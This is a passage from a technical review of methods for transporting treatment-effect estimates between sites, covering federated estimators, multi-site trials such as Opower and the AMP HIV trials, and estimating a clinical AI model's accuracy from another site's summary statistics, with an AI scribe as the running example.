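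In a simulation, researchers write the rules that generate the records, so they know the true effect and can repeat the study a thousand times with fresh data. They can measure *bias* (how far the estimates are off on average), *variance* (how much the estimates scatter) and *coverage* (how often the 95% confidence interval contains the true effect). The *root mean squared error* combines bias and scatter into the typical size of an error. When real patient records are split into sites, nobody knows the true effect, so the comparison shows only how far the methods disagree and how wide their intervals are. The results below come from simulated data or studies of medical treatments, and none concerns an AI tool.

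### Matching the pooled answer

An ordinary linear regression must give the same results from pooled summary statistics as from pooled records, apart from rounding error. The regression on patient data in section 2, run both ways, confirmed this.

ECO-ATE, which models and corrects for differences in outcomes between sites, has no such guarantee. Its target site must send fitted models in a form that the other sites can evaluate from a limited set of numbers, while an analyst with pooled records can use any model. Li and Duan measured the effect of this restriction in a simulation with one target site and three source sites, each with 2,000 records.

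Every record had one characteristic x, a treatment assigned at random with probability one half, and an outcome drawn from a gamma distribution, which is skewed and suits positive quantities such as costs or waiting times. Li and Duan varied how much the source sites' outcomes differed from the target's across five levels, starting from no difference, and ran 1,000 simulations at each level. Their formulas imply that at the largest difference, among people with the same x, the treatment effect at the first source site is about 73% of the effect at the target. It is 45% at the third source site and between those two figures at the second, depending on x.

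They compared four approaches:

- **Target-only.** The estimate was sound at every level of shift but less precise than ECO-ATE's.
- **Naive pooling.** This corrects for covariate shift and assumes that similar people have the same outcomes at every site. It was the most precise method when that was true, and it became biased as the shift grew.
- **ECO-ATE on pooled records.** This version could use a more flexible set of models.
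- **ECO-ATE on summary statistics.** It stayed on target at every level, and its 95% intervals had about the right coverage. It lost very little precision compared with the pooled-record version.

Naive pooling outperforms ECO-ATE when there is no shift because ECO-ATE uses some of its data to estimate shift parameters whose true value is zero. ECO-ATE's advantage over the target-only estimate shrank as the sites became less similar, and it was largest when all three source sites were included.

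The simulation favors ECO-ATE because its outcomes differ between sites in the way the method assumes. A gamma distribution with shape k and rate r has density proportional to yᵏ⁻¹·exp(−ry). If two sites have shapes k and k + d and the same r, the ratio of their densities is proportional to yᵈ = exp(d·log y), which is the exponential tilt of section 3 with log y as the function ξ. Li and Duan gave the method the correct function for each site. Supplying more functions than the shift needed reduced the gain in precision, but the method still beat the target-only estimate. They did not test leaving out a function that the shift needs, which a hospital could easily do when guessing how its outcomes differ from another's. The simulation also did not test adjustment for confounding, since a coin flip decided who got the treatment.

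### Seven states as seven sites

Li and Duan then used data from *All of Us*, a US research program that holds participants' health records centrally. They treated seven states as separate sites: Alabama, Florida, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. The patients had type 2 diabetes, and 733 took newer non-insulin drugs while 1,522 took insulin. The outcome was heart failure within five years. Each state was the target site in turn. The shift model let the log odds of heart failure differ between states according to six characteristics and the treatment, which makes seven parameters for each source state.

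ECO-ATE's variance was between 38% and 86% lower than the target-only estimate's. A state would need about 1.6 to seven times as many patients of its own to get the same reduction. The upper figure is about what an average state would get by counting the patients of all seven states as its own. That is a large gain for a method that also has to estimate seven parameters per source, although a state with few patients, or very few on one of the treatments, has more to gain than the average state.

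Li and Duan report that the two simpler methods did worse. Inverse-variance weighting gives one estimate for all seven states, so it suits only the states near the average. Naive pooling gave estimates they judged heavily biased for Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, the states furthest from the rest.

That judgment is hard to verify, because nobody knows the true effect in any state. New York had the highest target-only odds ratio, 0.466 (95% interval −0.040 to 0.971), and Alabama had the lowest, 0.116 (−0.013 to 0.245). The difference of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.27, so even these two states, the most extreme of the seven, could have the same true odds ratio. New York may really differ from the others, in which case naive pooling was biased there, or its own estimate may have come out high by chance.

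Confounding is a second problem. An odds ratio of 0.116 would mean the newer drugs cut the odds of heart failure by 88%. Doctors often prescribe insulin to patients with more advanced diabetes, and adjusting for blood sugar, age, other conditions and other drugs probably did not remove all of that difference. ECO-ATE estimates the same quantity as the target-only analysis, so it has the same confounding error but a narrower interval. Li and Duan recommend validating the findings with sensitivity analyses or randomized trials.

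The comparison also left out a version of ECO-ATE run on the pooled records, although those records were available. The evidence that the federated version loses little compared with the pooled one therefore comes only from the simulation.

### Borrowing a published number

The estimator of Hu and colleagues needs only a published number from the source site. Their simulations reproduced the efficiency paradox from section 2. With 500 records at the target site and 200 at the source site, the target-only estimate of a treatment effect had a root mean squared error of 0.125. Treating the published number as exact raised the error to 0.191, while their estimator lowered it to 0.109. With 200 records at the target site and 2,000 at the source site, both ways of using the published number cut the error from about 0.20 to 0.09. The estimator's 95% intervals covered the true effect between 93.6%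 and 95.2% of the time at every combination of sample sizes.

In those runs, both sites' records came from the same population. In a second set of simulations, the target site had 500 records and wanted the coefficients of two characteristics in a regression. The source site had 2,000 records and published a separate coefficient for each characteristic, but it had measured the second one with random error, which pulls a coefficient toward zero. When the error varied as much as the characteristic itself, the second published coefficient was half what it should have been.

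When one of the two published coefficients was wrong, using both without any check made both estimates less accurate. The root mean squared error rose from 0.11 to 0.43 for the first characteristic, which the source site had measured correctly, and from 0.11 to 0.83 for the second. None of the 95% intervals contained the true values. The adaptive version, which gives less weight to statistics that appear to differ between sites, performed almost as well as if the wrong coefficient had been excluded in advance.

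A coefficient that is half its proper size is easy to spot, so Hu and colleagues repeated the exercise with smaller measurement errors. The table gives the average width of the 95% interval for the second characteristic's coefficient, followed by the interval's coverage. The column headings reflect the size of the measurement error.

| Method | Published number 0.2% too small | 4% too small | 47% too small |
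|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only | 0.44, 95.4% | 0.44, 95.4% | 0.44, 95.4% |
| Published numbers used without a check | 0.26, 95.6% | 0.26, 83.0% | 0.26, 0.0% |
| Adaptive estimator, large-sample interval | 0.27, 95.8% | 0.27, 85.6% | 0.44, 95.3% |
| Adaptive estimator, re-bootstrap interval | 0.35, 97.0% | 0.38, 93.5% | 0.51, 97.9% |

In the middle column, the 4% error is too large to ignore but too small for 500 records to detect reliably, so the adaptive estimator keeps using the published number and reports an interval that is too short. Its estimate is still better on average than the target-only estimate, with a root mean squared error of 0.094 against 0.113. Using the published number therefore helps a hospital that wants only a best guess, but it may mislead one that has to decide whether an effect is clearly above some minimum.

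The re-bootstrap, section 3's method for widening such intervals, brought coverage back to 93.5%. The interval was 14% narrower than the target-only interval, compared with 37% narrower before the correction, so most of the apparent gain in precision was false. When the published number was badly wrong, the re-bootstrap interval was 15% wider than the target-only one, so using a published number with this correction can give a less precise estimate than ignoring it.

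Hu and colleagues also applied the estimator to data from real patients with *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach infection. A traditional Chinese medicine hospital had randomized 362 patients to a standard three-drug treatment, either alone or with traditional Chinese medicine. A Western-style hospital had given the standard treatment to all 110 of its patients. The published number they used was the second hospital's cure rate.

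| Method | Estimated benefit (percentage points) | Standard error | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only | 5.4 | 4.4 | 0.110 |
| Published cure rate treated as exact | 7.7 | 5.2 | 0.068 |
| Hu and colleagues' estimator | 6.3 | 3.9 | 0.055 |

Treating the second hospital's cure rate as exact made the estimate less precise than ignoring it, an example of the efficiency paradox in real data. The estimator instead moved the target-only figure by a little over a third of the 2.3-point gap between the hospitals' cure rates. Pooling the second hospital's 110 patients with the trial's 180 patients on standard treatment would have moved it by about the same amount, since they would make up 110 of the 290. The gain in precision was equivalent to adding about 95 patients to the trial.

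The adaptive version gave the same estimate, which Hu and colleagues read as a sign that the cure rate was transportable. This is plausible, since the two hospitals had the same treatment protocol and the same criteria for admitting patients to the study. But the data alone could hardly have shown otherwise, because the gap between the cure rates had a standard error of 5.4 points. The gap would have been statistically significant at the 5% level only above about 10.6 points, which is larger than the estimated benefit of 6.3 points. That benefit is significant at the 10% level Hu and colleagues used, including with the re-bootstrap (p = 0.074), but would not be at 5%.

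### Four regions of an HIV trial

The Antibody Mediated Prevention (AMP) trials tested infusions of VRC01, an antibody against HIV, in 4,611 people. They randomized participants within four regions: women in South Africa, women elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa, men and transgender people in Brazil and Peru, and men and transgender people in the United States and Switzerland. The antibody did not significantly reduce infections overall. Only 174 participants were diagnosed with HIV during follow-up, so each region's estimate is imprecise. Records from another region could make it much more precise if the participants in the two regions were similar enough.

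Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Protected Causal Survival Analysis Under Distribution Shift*, built a federated method for outcomes of this type, which measure how long people remain free of an event. Like FACE in section 3, it gives a source site less weight the more that site's estimate disagrees with the target's. They tested it on simulated data from five sites, with 300 records at the target site and 300 to 1,000 at each source site. The largest reduction in root mean squared error relative to the target-only estimate was 59%, when the target site's treated and untreated people were poorly matched. When they were well matched and every site had 300 records, the reduction ranged from about 4% to 24%. In the runs with an outcome shift, a meta-analysis that corrected only for covariate shift was badly biased, but the federated estimate was not.

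*Targeted Data Fusion for Region-Specific Survival Effects* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trials, gives the precision gains for every region. It estimates the difference between the antibody and placebo groups in the probability of remaining free of HIV. The table shows the standard error of the target-only estimate, then of the federated one, in percentage points.

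| Target region | Day 148 | Day 330 | Day 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 0.7 → 0.4 | 1.2 → 1.1 | 1.4 → 1.3 |
| Other sub-Saharan Africa | 0.9 → 0.5 | 1.2 → 1.1 | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Brazil and Peru | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.1 → 1.1 | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| United States and Switzerland | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.7 → 0.7 |

The gains are large at day 148 in three regions and small elsewhere. In the United States and Switzerland, the federated standard error for the average number of HIV-free days was slightly larger than the target-only one (2.85 days versus 2.76).

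Even the early gains need caution. For South Africa, the researchers also computed an estimate from the pooled records, assuming that similar people face the same risk in every region. This assumption should give the most precise estimate available, and it did at days 330 and 512, with standard errors of 0.8 and 0.9 points. At day 148, however, the pooled estimate's standard error was 0.5 points and the federated estimate's was 0.4, so the federated standard error may be too small. The method chooses its weights from the same data it uses for the estimate, and Liu and colleagues warn that the uncertainty this adds may matter when there are few events. At day 148 the estimated benefit in South Africa was 0.9 points in the federated analysis (p = 0.028) and 0.8 points in the target-only analysis (p = 0.257). The researchers examined many days and several measures of effect without correcting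 for the number of tests, and they conclude that there is no strong evidence of a benefit.

The weights raise the same doubt. For the South African placebo group at day 148, the method gave 77% of the weight to the United States and Switzerland, 12% to the rest of sub-Saharan Africa and 11% to South Africa. By week 80, 4.7% of the South African women on placebo had received an HIV diagnosis, compared with 1.9% of the placebo group in the United States and Switzerland. The early weights probably arose because too few infections had occurred anywhere by day 148 to tell the regions apart. By day 512, the weight on the United States and Switzerland had fallen to 12.5%, and the weight on South Africa had risen to 46.5%.

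Removing Brazil, Peru, the United States and Switzerland from the analysis changed the estimated probabilities for South Africa by at most 0.03 percentage points, but it nearly doubled the standard error for the placebo group at day 148, from 0.35 to 0.65 points. The early gain in precision for that group therefore came mostly from people who differed from the target population in sex, location and risk of infection.

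The weights also differed between the two papers. In the conference paper, South Africa had the highest weight on average, followed by the rest of sub-Saharan Africa. In the later paper, the United States and Switzerland had the most weight in the antibody group on all three reported days. The researchers had changed the formula for choosing weights, the list of characteristics and some of the models, and any of these changes could account for the difference. A hospital manager should not read such weights as a ranking of how similar other hospitals are to their own.

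In the later paper's simulations, the federated method reduced root mean squared error by up to about 23% in the main settings and by up to about 67% when overlap was poor, though coverage then sometimes fell below 95%. Larger source sites added little, because the estimate stays anchored to the target site's own records. Adding a very large hospital system may therefore help a group's smallest member less than the number of extra records suggests.

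### What a split dataset leaves out

Splitting one dataset into sites removes most of the practical differences between institutions. In the All of Us analysis, one team defined diabetes, heart failure and every drug group the same way for all seven states. According to *Multiply Robust Federated Estimation of Targeted Average Treatment Effects*, institutions follow different standards for collecting and coding data. If one hospital counts only the time a clinician spends typing and another counts all the time a note is open on the screen, a federated analysis will treat the difference as an outcome shift, a problem that none of the re-analyses above would have exposed.

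The sites in these studies are also not always institutions. The conference paper's second example split 7,874 people from a study of blood proteins into three "sites" defined by a biomarker, and its "treatment" was sex. This is a fair test of the mathematics but a poor guide to how hospitals differ.

Researchers who hold all the records can easily take a step that a real federation could not. In the later AMP analysis, the researchers estimated the density ratios by fitting a regression to the pooled characteristics of participants from different regions. They describe how sites could estimate the ratios from shared averages instead, but the published gains in precision come from the pooled regression.

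Hu and colleagues simulated target sites with 200 or 500 records, and Li and Duan simulated ones with 2,000, but the smallest hospital system in section 1 has only sixty clinicians with the scribe. The theory behind most of these intervals assumes large samples and may fail at sixty. Hu and colleagues found a hint of this when they gave their method the exact true value of the published statistic. Its 95% intervals had coverage of only 86% to 89% with 200 records at the target site, and about 91% to 93% with 500.

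Finally, a drug has the same composition in every state, whereas an AI scribe may change with a software update halfway through the study. Each patient also takes a drug separately, but clinicians can affect one another, for example when a scribe user finishes early and takes over some of a colleague's patients. Liu and colleagues assume that one participant's treatment does not change another's outcome, but acknowledge that this is doubtful even for an infectious disease. The assumption would often be false in a hospital department that shares its work.

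## Multi-site experiments: do effects carry over?

If researchers run the same randomized experiment at many sites, they can predict one site's result from the others and compare the prediction with the measured effect. The measured effect still contains some chance error, but randomization protects it from the confounding that made the seven-state diabetes comparison hard to interpret. The experiments below come from energy policy, psychology, development economics and education, and none concerns an AI tool.

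### Ten early sites and 101 later ones

The American company Opower contracted with electric utilities to mail their customers a Home Energy Report. This two-page letter compares a household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbors in houses of similar size and gives tips for saving energy. At almost every utility, Opower withheld the letters from a random control group. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) collects the results of 111 of these trials, which covered 8.6 million households and 58 utilities.

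The letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.31% in the first year, with effects ranging from 0.50% to 2.63% across sites. The standard deviation across sites was 0.45 percentage points and the average standard error was only 0.18, so chance explains little of the spread. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves a true standard deviation of about 0.41 points, almost a third of the average effect. Allcott used percentages because effects in kilowatt-hours varied even more relative to their average.

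Allcott had records on 508,295 households at the first ten sites. For the other 101 he had only summary statistics, including average household characteristics, which is roughly what a hospital coordinator would have. He kept the characteristics that changed the letter's effect, such as electric heating, house size and energy use relative to neighbors, and used them to predict the later sites' average effect in two ways. He reweighted the early households until their averages matched those of the later sites, and he separately fitted a linear regression for the effect and put in the later sites' averages.

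| | Average saving |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, no adjustment | 1.71% |
| Prediction for later sites, reweighted | 1.67% |
| Prediction for later sites, regression | 1.92% |
| Measured at the 101 later sites | 1.26% |

The last three figures also allow for how often each site mailed the letters, which changes the first by only 0.04 points. Reweighting left an error of 0.41 points, hardly better than no adjustment. The regression increased the error to 0.66 points. About 36% of homes at the later sites had electric heating, compared with 12% at the early ones, and those homes had saved about one point more in the early trials. The regression therefore raised its prediction by about 0.24 points, but the later sites saved less. For a national program, errors of this size would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

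Predictions for individual sites were no better. Allcott found no correlation between the predicted and measured effects, and 77 of the 101 predictions differed from the measured effect by more than chance would explain.

### Why the early sites were different

Part of the decline happened within utilities. Many began with their heaviest users, who have more electricity to save, and later extended the program to everyone else. On average, each new site at a utility saved 0.09 points less than the one before it.

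The utilities that joined early also differed from those that joined late. Utilities in richer, more environmentally minded areas were keener on the program, and their customers responded more to the letters. For-profit utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the program worked, and their customers responded less. Allcott thinks this pattern was mostly unintended, because neither Opower nor the utilities knew in advance where the letters would work best. Opower's founders talked to 50 to 100 utilities and went ahead with the first ten that agreed.

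Even with 111 trials, the utility characteristics Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the fall in effects between early and late sites. The early sites also differed from the late ones in some other way that nobody recorded.

Hospitals that take part in research are unusual too. Of 4,653 US hospitals, Allcott counted 1,722 that had hosted a drug trial. These hospitals are larger, perform more operations, offer more advanced technology and are more often in cities. Two trials of carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a neck artery, admitted only experienced surgeons and institutions with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled afterwards, but death rates were higher at hospitals outside the trials.

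Adding volunteer sites corrects this bias slowly. Ten sites drawn at random from the 111 would typically miss the overall average by about 0.14 points, while the first ten to join missed it by about 0.4. When Allcott added sites in the order they joined, the error came close to that of a random sample only once 10 to 30 sites were left to add. Adjusting for utility characteristics helped, but it was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and most groups of hospitals will be smaller than that.

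Allcott also estimated effects without using the control groups, for instance by comparing households before and after the letters began. Randomized results from other sites predicted a site's effect better than that site's own non-randomized estimates. A hospital that let clinicians choose whether to use the scribe may therefore learn more from trials elsewhere than from its own records.

### Psychology experiments repeated at many sites

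Allcott had only averages for the later sites, so better data might have improved his predictions. Psychology's replication projects allow a test with full records for both of the studies being compared, because many laboratories ran the same experiment and recorded the same characteristics of their participants. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, compared original studies with their replications and found little evidence that measured differences between participants contributed much to the differences in results. For some experiments the data were too noisy to tell.

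Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) followed with a larger analysis in *Beyond reweighting*, using two projects with 65 sites and 680 studies between them. For each experiment, they took every pair of sites, treated one as the source and the other as the target, and withheld the target's outcomes. They then predicted the target's estimate with a 95% interval, either assuming that the sites were alike or correcting for covariate shift.

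Although the laboratories had tried hard to run identical experiments, both the corrected and uncorrected intervals contained the target site's estimate less than 95% of the time. The corrected intervals sometimes contained it even less often than the uncorrected ones, because they understated the uncertainty that remained after the correction. Reweighting also did not reliably move the source site's estimate closer to the target's.

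According to Jin and colleagues, differences in the mix of participants explained less than 10% of the differences between sites in a study of welfare-to-work trials. That study, *Is it who you are or where you are?* (Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2021), reweighted every site to the same mix of participants and attributed the remaining variation to the sites themselves. Jin and colleagues do not give a single figure of their own for the share of variation that covariate shift explained.

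The share of variation in effects that site characteristics explain can be misleading when sites are small, because sampling noise looks like unexplained variation. Hoshino (2026), in *Identifying and Measuring Treatment-Effect Heterogeneity across Sites through Within-Site Randomization*, studied how a program's effect on household consumption varied among 40 villages in Honduras. Population and distance explained 14.0% of the variation before a correction for sampling noise and 62.1% after it. With only 40 villages, both figures are very uncertain. Still, a coordinator who sees estimates vary among hospitals should subtract the expected noise before concluding that the hospitals differ.

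### Using the measured shift to bound the rest

Jin and colleagues propose using measured characteristics to split the gap between two sites' effects into a part due to covariate shift and a remainder. In section 1's example, hospital B's average saving is 12 minutes, or 18 when reweighted to A's staff. If A measured a saving of 15 minutes, the gap would be 3 minutes, of which covariate shift would account for +6 and the remainder for −3.

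Nobody knows the remainder before the target site runs its own experiment. But in the replication data, after suitable scaling, it was usually smaller than the covariate shift, and it tended to be larger where the covariate shift was larger. This gives a prediction interval of

reweighted estimate ± t × s, where t = √( (1/L) Σ (x̄_target − x̄_source)² / Var(x) )

The sum runs over L uncorrelated characteristics, so t is the typical difference between the sites' averages, in standard deviations. The other factor, s, measures how much outcomes vary among similar people. If half the participants get the treatment and the analyst first subtracts the overall average from the outcomes, s is roughly twice the standard deviation of outcomes among similar people.

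In most of the experiments, the intervals contained the target's estimate about 95% of the time, and they were much narrower than worst-case bounds, which allow for the most damaging shift of a given size. When the researchers had data on other experiments at the same sites, they could estimate how large the remainder usually was and tighten the intervals further. Hospitals that had already run trials of other software together could do the same.

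The justification is that participants differ between laboratories because of many small accidents, which should affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics about equally. Deliberate differences may not follow that pattern. Jin and colleagues tried the method on 13 groups of participants that other researchers had chosen to be diverse, and the intervals were still valid, though wider than necessary.

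For hospitals, the formula could give an interval that is too wide or too narrow. If the standard deviation among similar clinicians is 20 minutes, s is about 40. If two hospitals' averages typically differ by 0.1 standard deviations, the interval is ±4 minutes, which is useful. But A and B differ by 1.5 standard deviations in their share of primary care clinicians, and on that characteristic alone the interval would be ±60 minutes. The two hospitals in section 4 had identical recorded staff, so t would be near zero and the interval would be very narrow. It would be centered on the wrong answer because the hospitals had very different shares of long-note writers.

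### Predicting for a site unlike the others

An AI system's effect can depend on traits of the site, such as how a hospital trains its clinicians. It is hard to learn from a few sites how these traits change the effect. Suppose one hospital has neither a training course nor human scribes and saves 20 minutes with an AI scribe, while another has both and saves 12. Together, the course and the human scribes reduce the saving by 8 minutes, but the data can't separate their effects. The saving at a third hospital with only the course is therefore unknown, however many clinicians the first two contribute.

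In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026), Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong tested a way to predict effects at a new site, using seven microcredit experiments, each in a different country. They held out one country at a time and predicted the effect of access to credit on household revenue from the other six. Their model has nine terms for the lending environment, built from interest rates, loan sizes and promotion, but six countries provide only five independent comparisons. They therefore computed the range of effects consistent with the data, then narrowed it by adding assumptions one at a time.

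The assumptions were that no term has an implausibly large influence, that higher interest rates do not make credit more beneficial, and that no squared or combined term matters more than any of the basic ones. Under all three assumptions, the range for Bosnia was 37 to 127 revenue units, and the experiment there measured 80. The range for Morocco was −1,653 to 4,763, and the experiment there measured 81.

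The Bosnian success is fragile. Before the third assumption was added, the range was almost 4,400 units wide, and a milder version of that assumption did not settle whether the effect was positive or negative. After allowing for sampling error, the 95% limits ran from −1,070 to 1,407. In four of seven ways of splitting the data for the calculation, no set of coefficients satisfied both the data and the assumptions. The more dependable result may be the method's warning about Morocco, whose lending environment lay mostly outside the variation among the other six countries.

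Education trials provide similar evidence. Olsen, Orr and colleagues (2023), in *Using a Multi-Site RCT to Predict Impacts for a Single Site*, predicted each site's effect from the other sites in a trial, using characteristics of the students, the schools, the program as delivered and the alternative to it. Their predictions were accurate only for programs whose effects barely varied between sites. For charter schools and teacher-preparation programs, the typical error was large enough that it can make an average program look ineffective. It exceeded 0.04, the average effect of educational programs on broad achievement tests in a recent synthesis.

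Effects averaged over many sites seem easier to predict. In *Transfer Estimates for Causal Effects across Heterogeneous Sites* (2023), predictions for five cash-transfer programs, each averaged over its sites, matched the sign and approximate size of the actual effects.

### What this means for a pooled estimate

The Opower figures give a rough idea of how much pooling can help when effects vary. Suppose the AI scribe saves an average of 12 minutes a day across hospitals and the saving varies in the same proportion as the letters' effect, so its standard deviation between hospitals is 3.8 minutes. The target hospital's own estimate has a standard error of 5 minutes.

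An estimate from one other hospital, chosen at random and measured with a standard error of 1, would typically miss the target's saving by 5.4 minutes, slightly more than the target-only estimate would. The average over a large random sample of hospitals would typically miss by 3.8 minutes. Combining that average with the target's own estimate, each weighted by its precision, reduces the typical error to 3.0 minutes if the average's precision accounts for variation between hospitals. More source sites or source records would not reduce it further.

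If the other hospitals are volunteers whose effects, like those at Opower's early sites, are about a third too large, their average is 16 minutes instead of 12. The same weighted estimate then typically misses by 3.9 minutes. This is still better than the 5 minutes from the local hospital's data alone, but the analyst would report a standard error of 3.0. Ordinary inverse-variance weighting ignores the variation between hospitals, so it would rely almost entirely on the volunteers and typically miss by about 5.5 minutes, which is negative transfer because the local data alone would do better.

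Allcott suggests that a group of hospitals can reduce this bias by choosing at random which members run the trial, or by making a special effort to recruit reluctant ones. Each hospital also needs both users and non-users of the scribe. Hoshino proves that if every site has only users or only non-users, the data cannot show how much effects vary among similar sites. Suppose half the hospitals with the scribe average 60 minutes of note-writing and half average 80, while half of those without it average 80 and half average 100. The scribe could be saving 20 minutes everywhere, or 40 minutes at half the hospitals and nothing at the rest.

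### Why AI tools may behave differently

An energy report is nearly the same treatment everywhere, and households receive it without doing anything. About 0.6% of them opted out in the first year. Allcott contrasts this with job training, which takes different forms at different sites. An AI scribe is probably closer to job training. Clinicians decide which visits to use it for and how carefully to edit its drafts, and each hospital decides how to train them. The effects of AI tools could therefore vary more than the effects of energy reports, in which case 3.8 minutes would underestimate the spread.

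Psychology experiments are short, and the laboratories copied one another's procedures. Jin and colleagues assume that everyone assigned to a treatment receives it, and they limit their conclusions to settings where sites differ by accident. But hospitals differ in staffing and record software because of choices their managers made.

Reweighting might work better for AI tools because institutions may be able to record information more relevant to the effect. The replication projects recorded characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology, which may have little to do with how people respond to a particular experiment. A hospital can record how long each clinician spent on notes before the scribe arrived, which directly affects how much time the scribe can save.

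Site size also affects how well a study can detect differences in effects between sites. Opower's sites averaged about 77,200 households, enough to measure each site's effect precisely. But in a US job-training evaluation with about 270 people per site, researchers could not rule out that the effect was the same everywhere. A group of hospitals with sixty scribe users each would have a similar problem.

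Timing is a bigger problem for an AI scribe than it was for the letters, whose basic design stayed the same while the program spread. If the vendor keeps improving the scribe, later hospitals will get a better product, but their clinicians might be less enthusiastic than the early adopters, and the two trends could cancel out in the average. To separate them, a coordinator needs to know which software version each site used, and needs some hospitals that joined at different times but used the same version.

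## From a model's accuracy to its effect at another site

A hospital that wants to install or update an AI system can rarely wait for a trial of that exact version. It may be able to find out how accurate the model would be for its own patients, or what happened when other hospitals tested earlier versions. Sites that share only summary statistics can provide either kind of evidence. The results below concern AI models that predict risks or raise alerts, and most of the evidence about effects comes from simulations.

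### Estimating accuracy from another site's averages

Suppose a developer holds patient records at a source site and wants to know how accurate a risk model would be at a target site that has published only a table of averages. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, reweight the source site's patients until they resemble the target site's, then measure the model's accuracy on the weighted patients. Say the model is right for 90% of patients under 65 and 70% of older ones. If 80% of the source site's patients are under 65 but only 30% of the target site's are, the model's accuracy is 86% at the source site and 76% after weighting.

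For each patient i, the developer lists the quantities that the target site averaged, zᵢ. The target site's averages are μ. The weights wᵢ solve this problem:

maximize −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢzᵢ = μ, Σ wᵢ = 1 and wᵢ ≥ 0

The constraints make the weighted averages equal the target site's. Usually many sets of weights satisfy them, and maximizing this sum, the entropy, picks the set closest to equal weights. The solution has the form wᵢ ∝ exp(ν·zᵢ), the exponential tilt from section 3.

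This method differs from the one in section 3 in what zᵢ contains. Medical papers often report separate averages for patients who had the outcome and those who did not, and the method can use both sets along with the outcome rate. The weights can therefore reproduce some outcome shifts as well as covariate shifts. If high blood pressure is more strongly associated with stroke at the target site, the gap between the two groups' averages for it will be larger there.

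Sometimes no such weights exist. If some of the target site's patients have kidney failure and none of the source site's do, no weighting can produce the right average. The same can happen when each average is attainable separately but no mixture of the source site's patients matches all of them at once, which is more likely with many statistics and few records. El-Hay and Yanover then minimize

‖Σ wᵢzᵢ − μ‖ + λ × (distance of the weights from equality)

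with λ set to one millionth, so the weights come as close to the target site's averages as they can. They warn that this version may have several different solutions.

Finding exact weights does not prove that the sites overlap. In section 3, hospital B could match A's share of primary care clinicians and its share of residents without employing any primary care residents.

### How large the errors are

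El-Hay and Yanover simulated sites that differed in how ten characteristics were correlated, and the target site reported only their averages and variances. The model's AUROC was about 0.84 at the source site and 0.73 at the target site. The method's estimates of the target site's AUROC had an average error of 0.011 when the correlations were similar and 0.043 when they differed strongly. Even the larger error is less than half the 0.11 error from assuming the source site's AUROC applied at the target site.

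They also used British primary care records to estimate how well three published scores would predict stroke among women with an irregular heartbeat in other databases. In three of six databases, the confidence interval for one score's estimated AUROC included the value that other researchers had measured. In two more, the estimate was closer to the measured value than the British AUROC was.

El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2025) later ran a larger test, in *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*, using five large US data sources. Each source in turn supplied the individual records, and the others supplied only summary statistics. The table gives the error that 95% of the estimates stayed within.

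| Measure | What it describes | 95th-percentile error |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How well the model ranks patients by risk | 0.03 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | How the average predicted risk compares with the actual rate | 0.08 |
| Brier score | Average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome | 0.0002 |
| Scaled Brier score | Improvement over giving everyone the average risk | 0.07 |

The Brier error looks tiny because Brier scores for rare outcomes are tiny. If 0.4% of patients have the outcome, a useless model that gives everyone a risk of 0.4% scores about 0.004, and an error of 0.0002 is 5% of that. The target site has also reported the outcome rate, which by itself nearly determines the score.

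*Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2023) describes an earlier test that shows where such estimates go wrong. The test also used five US databases. The models predicted which patients taking drugs for major depression would have a first fracture, seizure, gastrointestinal bleed, or bout of diarrhea or insomnia within a year of diagnosis. One set of models used only age and sex, and another added 84 items of medical history. The shared statistics were mainly how common each item was among patients with and without the outcome.

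The AUROC errors were largest for the models with only age and sex. In some cases the estimate was further from the target site's actual AUROC than the source site's own AUROC was. In some of those cases the software gave no estimate for the larger model, which suggests a lack of overlap between the sites that age and sex were too coarse to reveal. One database consisted almost entirely of people over 65 and another had almost none, so some pairs were bound to fail. El-Hay and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to be tested at the target site, and recommend using the method to discard weak models early.

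### Accurate predictions that do not help

Even if the estimate were perfect, the hospital would know how often the model will be right about its patients, but not whether using it will make anybody better off.

Clinicians may already know what the model predicts. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, comes with record software used by many US hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals that looked for reasons the model's accuracy varies between hospitals. Reweighting is meant for that kind of variation. But University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss on data from before patients received tests or treatment. An order for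 a blood test shows that a doctor already suspects an infection. A model that picks up such clues can have a high AUROC but add little to what the doctor knows, and reweighting would carry that AUROC over to the next hospital. To avoid this, both sites would have to restrict their statistics to predictions made before the first test or treatment.

Clinicians may also ignore the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) separates the *intent-to-treat effect*, the effect of offering people an AI system, from the *complier average causal effect*, the effect on those who use it because a trial offered it. For example, an AI scribe might save its users 20 minutes a day and have no effect on clinicians who are offered it but don't use it. The average saving per clinician would then be 6 minutes a day at a hospital where 30% use it and 18 minutes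 at one where 90% do. A coordinator who averages one hospital's effect of offering with another's effect of use is combining different quantities. The guidelines recommend reporting both effects, and the coordinator could also ask each site for its rate of use.

Over-trust is harder to see in summary statistics. A clinician who has seen a model be right for months may stop checking it, so its remaining mistakes do more harm than those of a model nobody trusted. Zhang and colleagues assume this in their method but do not measure it.

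### What an old trial says about a new version

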